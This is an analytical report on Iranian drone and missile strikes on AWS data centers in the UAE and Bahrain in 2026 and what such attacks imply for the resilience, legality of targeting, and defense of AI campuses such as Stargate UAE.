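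The Stack noted that AWS named drones as the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. AWS said drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and another had landed near a facility in Bahrain. It said the strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and that water from fire suppression had caused further damage in some cases. AWS has not said which facilities had which kinds of damage, or how many servers it lost.

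The Bahrain case suggests a drone can disable a data center without hitting it. AWS hasn't said what broke, but the zone lost power, which is consistent with damage to cables, transformers or switchgear outside the building.

By 2 March, 44 drones had got past the UAE's defenses. Drones hit two Amazon data centers there in one day. If a single drone hit each building, about one in 22 of the drones that got through struck an Amazon data center. Amazon owns a tiny share of the buildings in the UAE, so the two hits are unlikely to be chance, and the IRGC has claimed responsibility.

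### Why three zones were not enough

The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Software companies that run their products on AWS also lost service, and so did their customers. Grafana Labs, which makes tools for monitoring computer systems, lost its entire UAE service. Three days after the first strike, its engineers were still asking customers to set up again in another region, according to the company's *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026).

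AWS designed its main storage service to survive the total loss of one zone. The service kept working for most of a day after the first zone failed, and read and write errors rose only when the second failed. Databases that keep copies in three zones have a similar limit. They commonly need two of the three to agree before they accept a change, which prevents disconnected parts of the system from recording different bank balances. If only one zone survives, a database with this rule cannot accept changes.

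The design works well if zones fail independently. Suppose each zone has a one in 1,000 chance, p, of being down on any given day. The chance that at least two of the three are down is then 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million, which is equivalent to one day in roughly 900 years.

That assumption does not hold in a war. If a war came once in 20 years and gave each zone a 50% chance of a serious hit, the same formula would give a 50% chance of losing at least two zones, so the region would fail about once in 40 years. These inputs are invented, but any plausible risk of war would outweigh the risk of two unrelated breakdowns.

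AWS typically places a region's zones many kilometers apart but within 100 km of one another, so that data can pass between them quickly. That distance protects against a fire, a flood or a failed substation, but offers little protection from an attacker who can send drones to several zones.

Another region in the Gulf wasn't a safe fallback either. Kong, a company whose software manages traffic between applications, tried to move its service from the UAE to Bahrain but found that "critical AWS services are not responding" there, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By that evening its engineers had restored part of the service, but customers still could not change their settings. AWS advised customers to recover their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

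Bahrain at first lost only one zone, and its region kept running for about a month. Many customers used that time to leave, and Amazon said a large number were already operating from other parts of the world. The zones therefore did some good even in a war, since customers in Bahrain had weeks to move, while those in the UAE had less than a day before the second zone failed.

### The later strikes and Iran's claims

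Iran went on to claim more than anyone else has confirmed.

| Date | Place | Iran's claim | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Responsibility for the strikes | Amazon confirmed two direct hits and one nearby strike |
| 1 April | Amazon cloud site in Bahrain | Site destroyed | Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company's site; Amazon later confirmed losing a second zone in April |
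| Spring | Oracle site in Dubai | Site struck | No confirmed damage to an Oracle data center |
| 21 July | Amazon sites in Bahrain | Sites destroyed by cruise missiles | Satellite images reportedly show damage of unknown severity |

AWS's Bahrain region had another disruption in late March. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), published on 24 March, cites a Reuters report that drone activity had affected operations for the second time that month. AWS did not list the disruption as a new event on its public dashboard, where it had stopped posting detailed updates on 3 March.

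The 1 April strike did more lasting harm. It hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosts Amazon systems, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire after an Iranian attack but did not name Amazon. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

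AWS said in September that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April and that the region had then become unavailable. AWS did not give the day or mention the Batelco site, but the 1 April strike is the most likely cause. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) had wrongly described the disruption as temporary.

The Bahrain site was first damaged on 2 March. CNN dates the first attack to 30 April, almost certainly confusing it with an AWS dashboard update that day. In that update, its first in eight weeks, AWS said that the region was unavailable and that repairs would take several months. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), by the outage tracker Pingoru, marks the Bahrain failure as resolved on 21 April, but Amazon never reported a recovery.

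On 21 July the IRGC said it had used several cruise missiles to destroy Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. BTW Media reported that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed the attack. The best evidence for it is a Bloomberg analysis of satellite images, which *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes. Bloomberg found damage at two sites but could not determine how severe it was. The images came from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose sharpest pictures have pixels 10 meters across, so an analyst can spot a burned roof but not a wrecked chiller.

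Iran had already claimed in April to have destroyed an Amazon center in Bahrain, so its July claim of destruction deserves some skepticism. The July strike probably had little effect on Amazon's customers in any case, because Amazon had moved operations off the site since early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). The missiles could still have ruined equipment that Amazon hoped to salvage. AWS gave up on the Bahrain data eight weeks after the strike, but its explanation mentioned only the damage from March and April.

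### A repair measured in hours, then months

Over two months, AWS's estimate of the repair time rose from several hours to several months.

| Date of notice | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | – |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 3 March | "Prolonged" | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | Next update "in the coming months" | Next update in early 2027 |

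Some of the early optimism was reasonable, because software can be fixed faster than a building. By 3 March, AWS engineers had changed the UAE storage service so that customers could save new files and read them back. But many files saved before the strikes remained inaccessible, and restoring full access to them depended on repairing the damaged data centers.

In September AWS admitted that it would never recover some of the data. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS could not restore anything held only in the first zone it lost in the UAE, or anything held only in the Bahrain region. AWS said most customers had already moved, but some had waited too long or had been unable to move. The database company MongoDB had already warned customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases in Bahrain could not be moved,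 backed up or restored.

AWS had been urging customers to consider moving since the first days of March, although Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* presented the advice to leave as new. The new development in September was that some customers no longer had any reason to wait.

The UAE region may also have got worse after March. AWS said on 3 March that the region's third zone was operating normally, but in September it listed that zone among those affected, without giving a reason. There is no public report of a strike on the third zone, so the cause may have been its dependence on the other two.

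In mid-November AWS still marked both regions as disrupted, and it has not since announced a reopening or a date for one. The aluminum smelter at Al Taweelah, by contrast, had an estimated recovery time of up to a year. By early December the AWS outage had lasted nine months. Aramco took 11 days to restore its output after the attack on Abqaiq.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Haranas reports that Amazon committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, and that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter. In March AWS attributed the delay to the need to repair the buildings, cooling and power, coordinate with local authorities, and keep its staff safe. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has also delayed hardware deliveries to the region. The strongest reason to wait may be that the war hasn't ended. A company that installs new servers while missiles are still landing may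 lose them too, and ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage.

The nine months are therefore a poor estimate of how long the work takes, though they may be a reasonable guide to how long a cautious owner stays away.

### Why Iran attacked Amazon

The IRGC has given several reasons for targeting Amazon. In March it said it hit the company for supporting the US military, according to Haranas. In April it presented the Bahrain strike as retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians and as its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC said it attacked seven sites in that operation, including the Amazon center, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July it cited a US strike on a nuclear power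 plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

Iran also announced that it would attack technology companies. In March the IRGC listed 29 technology targets, and Drecksler names Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle among the companies it threatened that month. On 31 March it threatened 18 companies by name. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*, they included Apple, Intel, Tesla and G42, the developer of Stargate UAE. The Batelco strike came a day later.

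The IRGC's claim about the US military has some basis. Since 2022 Amazon has shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It is not publicly known whether the buildings in the UAE or Bahrain did any work for American forces. The Pentagon's most sensitive computing runs in separate facilities, mostly in the United States, so the contract alone doesn't show that these buildings mattered to the military.

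Iran also has reasons to target data centers that it doesn't need to announce. They belong to famous American companies, they can't be moved, and losing one disrupts daily life without the death toll of a strike on a hotel. They are also central to the Gulf states' plans for life after oil, so an attack on one puts pressure on both Washington and the host country.

### When a data center is a lawful target

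The laws of war apply to both sides, whoever started the fighting. The main test comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Iran and the United States signed but never ratified. Most governments and lawyers still regard the core of the test as binding on all states.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center is normally civilian, but it can become a lawful target if armed forces use it to plan strikes, process intelligence or run communications, even if most of its customers are banks and shops.

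An attack is also unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The attacker must take feasible precautions, such as checking what the building is used for and choosing a weapon and a time that limit harm to civilians.

Cloud computing makes each of these steps harder. A military program may run in one building today and another tomorrow, and an outsider can't tell from a satellite image whose data is on which server. If the program can move abroad in minutes, destroying the building may bring no real advantage. Lawyers also disagree about which civilian losses count. Many would exclude a day without mobile banking as an inconvenience, but patients could die if a hospital loses their records. Lawyers are also divided over whether data, such as that of Amazon's customers in Bahrain, is itself an "object" that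 the law protects.

Under this test, some of the IRGC's reasons are much stronger than others. Support for the US military could justify a strike if the building provided it and the advantage outweighed the harm, but Iran has published no evidence of such support. The July strike looks especially hard to justify on this ground, because Amazon had moved its operations away months earlier and a disused data center contributes little to a war effort.

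The treaty forbids reprisals against civilian property, so it does not permit such attacks as retaliation for assassinations or for Darkhovin. The ban is less settled for states that never ratified the treaty, but American wrongdoing would still not make a bank's servers a military target.

US forces also attacked an Iranian data center during the war. Under the same test, the legality of that strike depends on what the center was doing for Iran's armed forces. The attack and the Pentagon's legal manual both make it harder for Washington to argue that data centers should be off limits. The manual counts objects that sustain a war effort, including some economic ones, as possible targets. Many other governments reject that view as too broad. If Iran adopted it, a wide range of commercial computing in the Gulf would become easier to attack lawfully.

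An AI campus could be easier to justify as a target than an ordinary cloud site. If an army used models on the campus to analyze intelligence or choose targets, the campus would contribute fairly directly to military action. An owner could strengthen the campus's legal protection by keeping military work out and saying so publicly, but this would do little to stop an attacker who doesn't believe the owner or doesn't care.

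### From a cloud building to a gigawatt

Amazon does not publish the size of the buildings that Iran hit, but a large cloud data center typically draws a few tens of megawatts. A 1 GW campus might have 20 buildings of 50 MW each. At 2 kW per chip, each building would hold about 25,000 chips. If the campus cost $50 billion, each building's share would be $2.5 billion, more than 70,000 times the cost of a $35,000 drone. A single drone would be unlikely to destroy everything inside, but the fires at Amazon's data centers led to water damage and power loss well beyond the point of impact.

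Water could be a bigger problem in an AI data center than in an ordinary one. The servers are packed more tightly and cost far more per rack, so a burst sprinkler pipe would soak equipment worth more. Many of these servers also depend on liquid cooling and would have to shut down within minutes if the pumps stopped. No AI cluster has been through a fire of this kind, so any estimate of the share of chips that would survive is a guess.

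Shared power is another weakness. In the UAE, firefighters cut power to a whole facility and did not allow it back on immediately. If they had to cut power at a campus substation, a fire in one building could shut down the other 19. An owner can limit this risk by giving each building its own switchgear and cooling, and by agreeing with the fire service beforehand on what can stay on during a fire.

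In AWS's terms, an AI campus is at best a single availability zone. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so operators prefer to keep them close together, often on one site. But training tolerates interruptions better than banking does, because stopping a run doesn't lock anyone out of an account. Kong's failed move to Bahrain is a good reason to keep the saved copy of a run outside the Gulf.

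Inference is closer to what Amazon was doing. An operator can send users' requests to another country, much as most of Amazon's customers moved their systems to other regions. It can't do this if a government or company requires its data to stay in its home country, and AWS warned customers to consider such rules when choosing where to move. A Gulf government that wants its AI systems on its own soil would have to choose between following that rule and keeping the service running.

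Amazon's customers could also move their work elsewhere, since the two damaged regions were a small part of its worldwide cloud. Even so, the surviving UAE zones ran short of some machines within hours. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is. The users of a lost gigawatt cluster would have to look for half a million chips amid that scarcity.

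## Stargate UAE: a campus named as a target

On 3 April 2026 Iran threatened Stargate UAE, an AI cluster in Abu Dhabi that is probably many times larger than the Amazon data centers Iran had already hit. At the time, the cluster was still under construction and had no working chips. Its first two buildings were complete by early December, so a strike could soon do much more damage than it would have in the spring.

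### The project and its missing tenant

The UAE and the United States announced the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025 as a single 26-square-kilometer site with 5 GW of capacity. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster with an announced cost of $30 billion. G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoun is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, so he also has a say in how the country defends the project.

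G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is building the cluster, and the other partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Under the original plan, G42 would pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The governments intended it to serve foreign customers as well as Emirati ones. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* said American cloud companies could use it to serve nearly half of the world's population with low latency.

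Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they are now entering commissioning, and crews are preparing for the next phase. Commissioning tests the power, cooling and backup systems under load before a building can serve customers.

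A year earlier, UAE Preferred reported in *Stargate UAE On Track for 2026 Launch* (2025) that the first 200 MW would come online in the third quarter of 2026, so the project is at least a few months behind schedule. The delay is small for a site 200 to 300 km from Iran in a year of war. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that work continued throughout, with extra measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting.

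The full gigawatt is still some way off. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October that G42 expected to finish it in three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, gives a slightly earlier median estimate of January 2028 in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, though its latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of a third building. The other 4 GW may never be built on the same site, because the UAE is considering spreading them across the country.

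It is less clear who will use the buildings. US and Emirati officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant, which would eventually take all of Stargate UAE, or 20% of the campus. In September, people familiar with the matter said OpenAI still had not signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to the Journal but had told Reuters a few days earlier that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

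OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to Abu Dhabi in early November to sign agreements. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) linked them to the company's search for new funding. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that regional funds were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI still wants Emirati customers and money, but nothing in the published outline of the November agreements shows that it has made the separate decision to rent a gigawatt of chips within range of Iran.

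Until OpenAI signs, G42 carries most of the war risk. It is paying for the buildings and, according to Epoch AI, probably owns the chips too.

### The threat of 3 April

The threat came in a video from Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in the IRGC. It showed a satellite image of the campus with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Zolfaghari said Iran would strike if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

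The exact location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base. The site would not have been hard to find, because a building site of this size is visible on commercial satellite images, which Epoch AI has used to date the land clearing to June 2025.

The video was part of a quick escalation against technology companies. The IRGC's list of 18 companies, published three days earlier, included two of the campus's American partners, Cisco and Oracle, according to ifeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). G42 was reportedly on the list too. The Batelco strike in Bahrain followed on 1 April, and the ceasefire began five days after the video.

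### Why Iran may have held back

There is no sign that Iran has carried out the threat. Reuters' September account of the campus mentions the damaged Amazon data centers but no hit on Stargate UAE, and Khazna finished both buildings on a schedule that left little time for major repairs.

Iran may have spared the campus because Zolfaghari's threat depended on Trump carrying out his own, and the ceasefire apparently came before Trump had done so. Iran also had a reason to wait, because destroying the campus would have ended its use as a deterrent. Iran had weapons available, since it fired 23 ballistic missiles at the UAE the day after the video.

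The condition explains less about later events. The US strike on the Darkhovin nuclear plant in July came close to meeting it, but the IRGC responded by attacking Amazon's sites in Bahrain. Iran may not have counted an unfinished plant as a power plant, or it may have had other reasons to leave Stargate UAE alone.

One such reason is that the campus was unfinished. The strikes on Amazon disrupted banking and payments across the region within hours. A strike on Stargate UAE would have wrecked concrete and cranes and perhaps killed foreign builders, but no customer would have lost service. This explanation fits the events of the spring well, but it isn't conclusive. Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site in July, after Amazon had already moved its operations off it, and an empty building can still be worth hitting if the aim is to frighten investors.

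Air defense could also be the reason, either because it deterred Iran or because it stopped an attack. The UAE's published totals don't show where each missile or drone was heading, so they could include some aimed at the campus. But Iran publicized its attacks on Amazon and Oracle, including some that nobody could confirm, so it would probably have announced an attack on Stargate UAE too, even if the attack failed.

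Finally, Iran may be keeping the threat in reserve. It can easily repeat the threat in any future crisis, with more force as chips arrive at the campus. No direct evidence shows that Iran is planning this, but it would benefit from waiting even without a plan.

The unmet condition and the unfinished site together seem to best explain what happened in April. Neither is likely to protect the campus much in future. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes in early December, and the site will no longer be unfinished when its first chips start running.

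The threat may also have partly achieved its purpose without a strike. Writing in May, Middle East Institute analyst Soliman (2026), whom DW quoted on the UAE's advantages, argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran designed its attacks on data centers to "create hesitation" about the UAE's AI plans, and that it failed. But the stalled lease and the revised layout, both reported in September, look much like hesitation. Still, officials began to review their plans soon after Iran's first attacks on the Gulf, weeks before the video, so those attacks probably influenced them more than Zolfaghari did. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to delay.

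### Near an air base

Al Dhafra has come under fire in this war, as it did from the Houthis in 2022. A campus near the base benefits somewhat from the base's defenses. A Patriot battery there may cover a nearby site, though it could not cover one 50 km away. The radars and short-range weapons that guard the base against drones could also warn the campus earlier and occasionally intercept a drone headed for it.

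Dennis Murphy, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted by Small Wars Journal, described commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without air defenses of their own. The air defenses at nearby Al Dhafra give Stargate UAE some protection, but they belong to the base, and if interceptors ran short, commanders would probably protect aircraft and troops first.

The drawback is that Iran has good military reasons to attack the base. A missile aimed at a runway is unlikely to hit a building several kilometers away unless it malfunctions. Jammed drones and falling debris are a greater danger. Wreckage from a ballistic missile intercepted 15 km up can land almost 15 km away, so a campus near a defended base may lie under the path of intercepted missiles even if Iran isn't targeting it.

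A rough calculation suggests that the risk from any one piece of debris is small. If heavy debris landed evenly within 15 km of the base, an area of about 700 square kilometers, and the whole campus lay inside that area, each piece would have about a 3.7% chance of landing on the campus's 26 square kilometers. If the two finished buildings and their outdoor equipment cover 0.2 square kilometers, the chance of hitting them would be about one in 3,500. With 100 heavy pieces, the chance of at least one hit on the buildings or equipment would be about 3%. Real debris falls unevenly, mostly along the missile's path, so the true figure depends heavily on where the campus lies relative to the base and the launch sites.

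On these assumptions, debris alone poses a modest risk to two buildings and a larger one to a crowded campus. A deliberate attack is still the main danger. The base makes such an attack harder to carry out, but it would also let Iran claim that it had been aiming at American forces.

### Three billion dollars a building

At the announced $30 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 MW would cost $6 billion, or $3 billion for each of the two buildings. Other estimates are higher.

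| Basis | Cost of 1 GW | First 200 MW | Each building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cost of Stargate UAE | $30 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimate | $37.9 billion | $7.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Low end of Jensen Huang's range | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The announced figure may leave out some of the servers, which make up most of the cost. It may also be out of date.

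Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The actual number of chips will be lower because each will do more work than an H100. At 2 kW per chip, 200 MW can run about 100,000 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. That would fit Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Mujtaba calls the likely choice in *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. Each building would then hold about 50,000 chips, more than the 35,000 that the United States cleared for G42 in November 2025.

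The campus now has only two buildings, so losing one would remove half of its capacity. If Khazna builds eight more of the same size, losing one would remove about a tenth. Losing one of the first two would matter even less by then, because later chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 the first two buildings will draw 20% of the cluster's power but supply only 12.5% of its computing, or about 6% each.

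Adding buildings also gives an attacker more to aim at. AI data centers are usually bigger than the cloud facilities Iran hit, which makes them easier targets and more expensive to protect, according to *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA* (2026), a summary of the Journal article by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. A larger campus is therefore more likely to be damaged in an attack, but less likely to lose most of its capacity to a single hit.

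### What a hit would do to a training run

The chips in a large training run work in step, so if one of two buildings goes offline, the chips in the other have to stop within seconds, even if they are undamaged. The operator then restarts the run from its last saved state on the remaining machines.

The saved state is small enough to send abroad. With a common training method, it takes up about 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would be 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transmit in about 19 minutes. An operator could send a full copy out of the Gulf every hour.

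If a strike came at a random moment between hourly saves, the run would lose half an hour of work on average, plus any work done while the last copy was still being transferred. For 100,000 chips, half an hour is 50,000 chip-hours, which would cost $150,000 at $3 per chip-hour. That is trivial compared with the cost of a $3 billion building.

The slower pace afterwards is the larger setback. If a run has r days left and loses a fraction f of its chips, it will need about r/(1 − f) days to finish on the rest. With 60 days left, losing one of two buildings would stretch the remaining time to 120 days, while losing one of ten would stretch it to about 67.

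This formula is optimistic because it assumes the surviving building still has power, cooling and a working network, and engineers can quickly adapt the run to fewer chips. A very large model may not fit in the remaining chips' memory. A company with another big cluster would probably move the run there if it were willing to interrupt that cluster's other work.

### What it would do to users

Inference is easier to divide. A single copy of a model usually runs on a small group of chips, from a few to perhaps a hundred, and each group serves its own users. When a building goes offline, its users lose their connections immediately, but the groups in the other building can keep running.

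The effect of losing a building depends on how busy the site was and how many buildings it had. Suppose users were occupying 70% of the site's chips. If one of two equal buildings failed, only 50% of the chips would remain, so about 29% of requests would have to wait, go to a smaller model or go to another site. If one of ten equal buildings failed, the remaining 90% could serve everyone.

Distance would add little delay to requests sent abroad. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 6,000 km route to Western Europe adds around 60 milliseconds to the round trip. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. Finding idle chips there would be harder, and some government data may have to stay in the UAE.

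Stargate UAE seems likely to do a lot of inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If these organisations came to depend on it for daily work, losing it would disrupt them immediately, much like the Amazon outage. A training run that finished two months late would cost its owner money and might lose it a lead over competitors, but nobody outside the company would notice straight away.

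### Replacing what was lost

Repair times would vary widely with the damage. Pumps, pipes and cables might take weeks or months to replace, and an owner can keep spares. Large transformers usually take the longest of the electrical equipment, since buyers have commonly waited two years or more for them in recent years. Khazna took about 18 months to clear the land and finish two buildings, so rebuilding one from nothing would probably take about as long if work could start at once.

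The wait for replacement chips would depend on the US government as well as on Nvidia. Epoch AI cites reports that G42 and Oracle can together acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Replacing the 50,000 in one building would use half a year's allowance and delay the next buildings. Even without a strike, the full gigawatt would take half a million chips, or five years' allowance, although it would need fewer newer chips because each draws more power. After a strike, US officials might approve replacements quickly to show support for an ally, or they might question sending more scarce chips to the same place.

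### Power and water from outside

The campus could also lose service without being hit, because it depends on the national grid. The UAE Embassy statement said nuclear, solar and gas power would supply it. In 2026 a drone struck a generator at the Barakah nuclear plant, and operators closed the Habshan gas complex after interceptions overhead.

At full power, Stargate UAE alone would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, about 6% of the electricity the country used in 2025. UAE data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours that year, roughly 2%, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate cited in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). The planned 5 GW could take power equal to a quarter of current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If war damage caused an electricity shortage in August, the government would probably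 cut off the campus before it cut off people's air conditioning.

Backup generators can cover a short outage, but a longer one would require fuel deliveries. At about a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW cluster would burn 6 million liters a day, or about 200 tanker trucks' worth. An operator would do better to pause training and save the fuel for inference.

The campus's water needs depend on its cooling system, which Epoch AI lists as unknown. Systems that evaporate water typically use one to two liters per kilowatt-hour, or 24 to 48 million liters a day for 1 GW. The UAE gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants on the coast, which are also exposed to attack. Sealed systems that release heat through dry coolers or chillers use very little water but more electricity.

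Most of the chips should survive a loss of power or cooling if they shut down safely, but they lose value while idle. If the first $6 billion of buildings and equipment loses its value over five years, each day of outage wastes about $3.3 million.

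## Dispersing, burying and defending the UAE campus

The two finished buildings of Stargate UAE stand above ground on the original Abu Dhabi site, but much of the remaining 5 GW may go elsewhere. The UAE was quietly revising the plan in September 2026 because of the war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the project, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

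Four of the six sources said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country, and that officials were considering air defenses and building some of the facilities underground. Two sources expected the first phase to continue with some added protection against air attack and the rest to be spread across several locations. They said the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains. Three sources said the redesign included interceptors and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

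G42 replied that work on the campus was going as planned, and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Work could be going as planned while the details are under review, since the reported changes mostly affect later phases. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or what the changes would do to the cost and schedule.

No final plan has appeared since. The project was still under review on 17 November, according to il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026). Khazna is preparing for the next phase, but nobody has announced how much of it will be built on the original site. Nagraj reports that the company is about to deliver a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, a small emirate north-east of Dubai, so it would already have experience with building a site of one or two buildings that size.

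### Five sites instead of one

Dispersal keeps a single attack, fire or power failure from taking out most of the capacity, but it doesn't reduce the damage to a building that is hit.

Suppose 1 GW consists of ten 100 MW units, the size of each finished building in Abu Dhabi. All ten could stand on a single campus, or they could be split into pairs across five sites.

| | One campus of ten units | Five sites of two units |
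|---|---|---|
| One hit destroys one unit | 100 MW lost (10%) | 100 MW lost (10%) |
| A whole site goes down | 1,000 MW lost (100%) | 200 MW lost (20%) |
| Average loss per hit, if one hit in ten takes down the whole site | 190 MW (19%) | 110 MW (11%) |

If each hit destroys exactly one 100 MW unit, dispersing the units does not change the expected loss per hit. Dispersal does reduce the largest possible loss at a single site, from 1 GW to 200 MW.

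The last row allows for shared power, which could let one hit shut down a whole campus. If one hit in ten shut down the single campus, its average loss would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 190 MW. Dispersal therefore lowers the average loss somewhat when buildings share power and cooling, but an owner could get much of that benefit on one campus by giving each building its own equipment.

Dispersal doesn't limit the damage from a long campaign, because ten accurate hits would destroy ten units whether they were on one campus or spread across several. At the early pace of 230 drones a day, Iran could send 46 a day at each of five sites. No site in the UAE would be out of range, since even the southern border is only a little over 400 km from the Iranian coast.

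### Training across distant sites

Inference is easy to split between sites, but training is harder. At every step, the chips use different batches of data to work out how the model's parameters should change, then average the results before the next step. Chips that share the work of a single layer of the model also exchange data many times within each step. Engineers keep those exchanges inside one building, where a signal takes microseconds, and send only the averaging traffic between sites.

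That traffic is large but manageable. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of updates is 2 terabytes. In a common method, N sites pass their updates around a ring, and each site sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the updates. With five sites, this is 3.2 terabytes per step. To finish the exchange in 10 seconds, each site needs a connection of about 2.6 terabits per second, and a single pair of modern optical fibers can carry several times that. Distance adds little delay, since 100 km of fiber adds only a millisecond to the round trip.

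Training a model across several data centers is well established, since Google trained its first Gemini model this way in 2023. Some newer methods average the updates only once every few hundred steps, which greatly reduces traffic between the data centers but can make training slightly less efficient.

The cable would be a small part of the budget. Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race to control the data* (2026) describes an undersea system that the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo is building around the Gulf. It will run almost 2,000 km, carry up to 720 terabits per second and cost over $500 million, or roughly $250,000 per kilometer. At that price, 1,000 km of cable between Emirati sites would cost about $250 million, less than 1% of the $30 billion announced for the first gigawatt.

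The links between sites add new ways for a training run to fail. If the sites train in step, losing one site or its connection stops all of them, so each site needs at least two separate cable routes. Buried cable is hard to hit from the air, but missiles and drones can more easily hit the buildings that house the switching equipment. If one of the five sites were lost with 60 days of training left, the run would take 75 days to finish on the other four once engineers had restarted it.

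Foreign users would depend on longer routes. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Jesse Marks, an analyst who writes on Gulf security, notes that the Gulf's undersea cables pass through the Strait of Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandab, and recommends extra overland cables and satellite backup. Satellites could carry text to and from a chatbot, but they have far too little capacity for the data that sites must exchange to average their updates during a large training run.

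### More places to defend

One THAAD battery might protect several sites from ballistic missiles, but every site would need its own short-range weapons against drones.

A gun has about 80 seconds to fire at an approaching drone. If it needs ten seconds for each target, it can stop eight drones. Stopping 50 drones arriving together would take seven guns, all placed where they can fire at the same group. Iran could send all 50 to any one of the five sites, so protecting each site as well as a single campus would take 35 guns. The UAE could reasonably accept fewer, because each site would hold only a fifth of the capacity.

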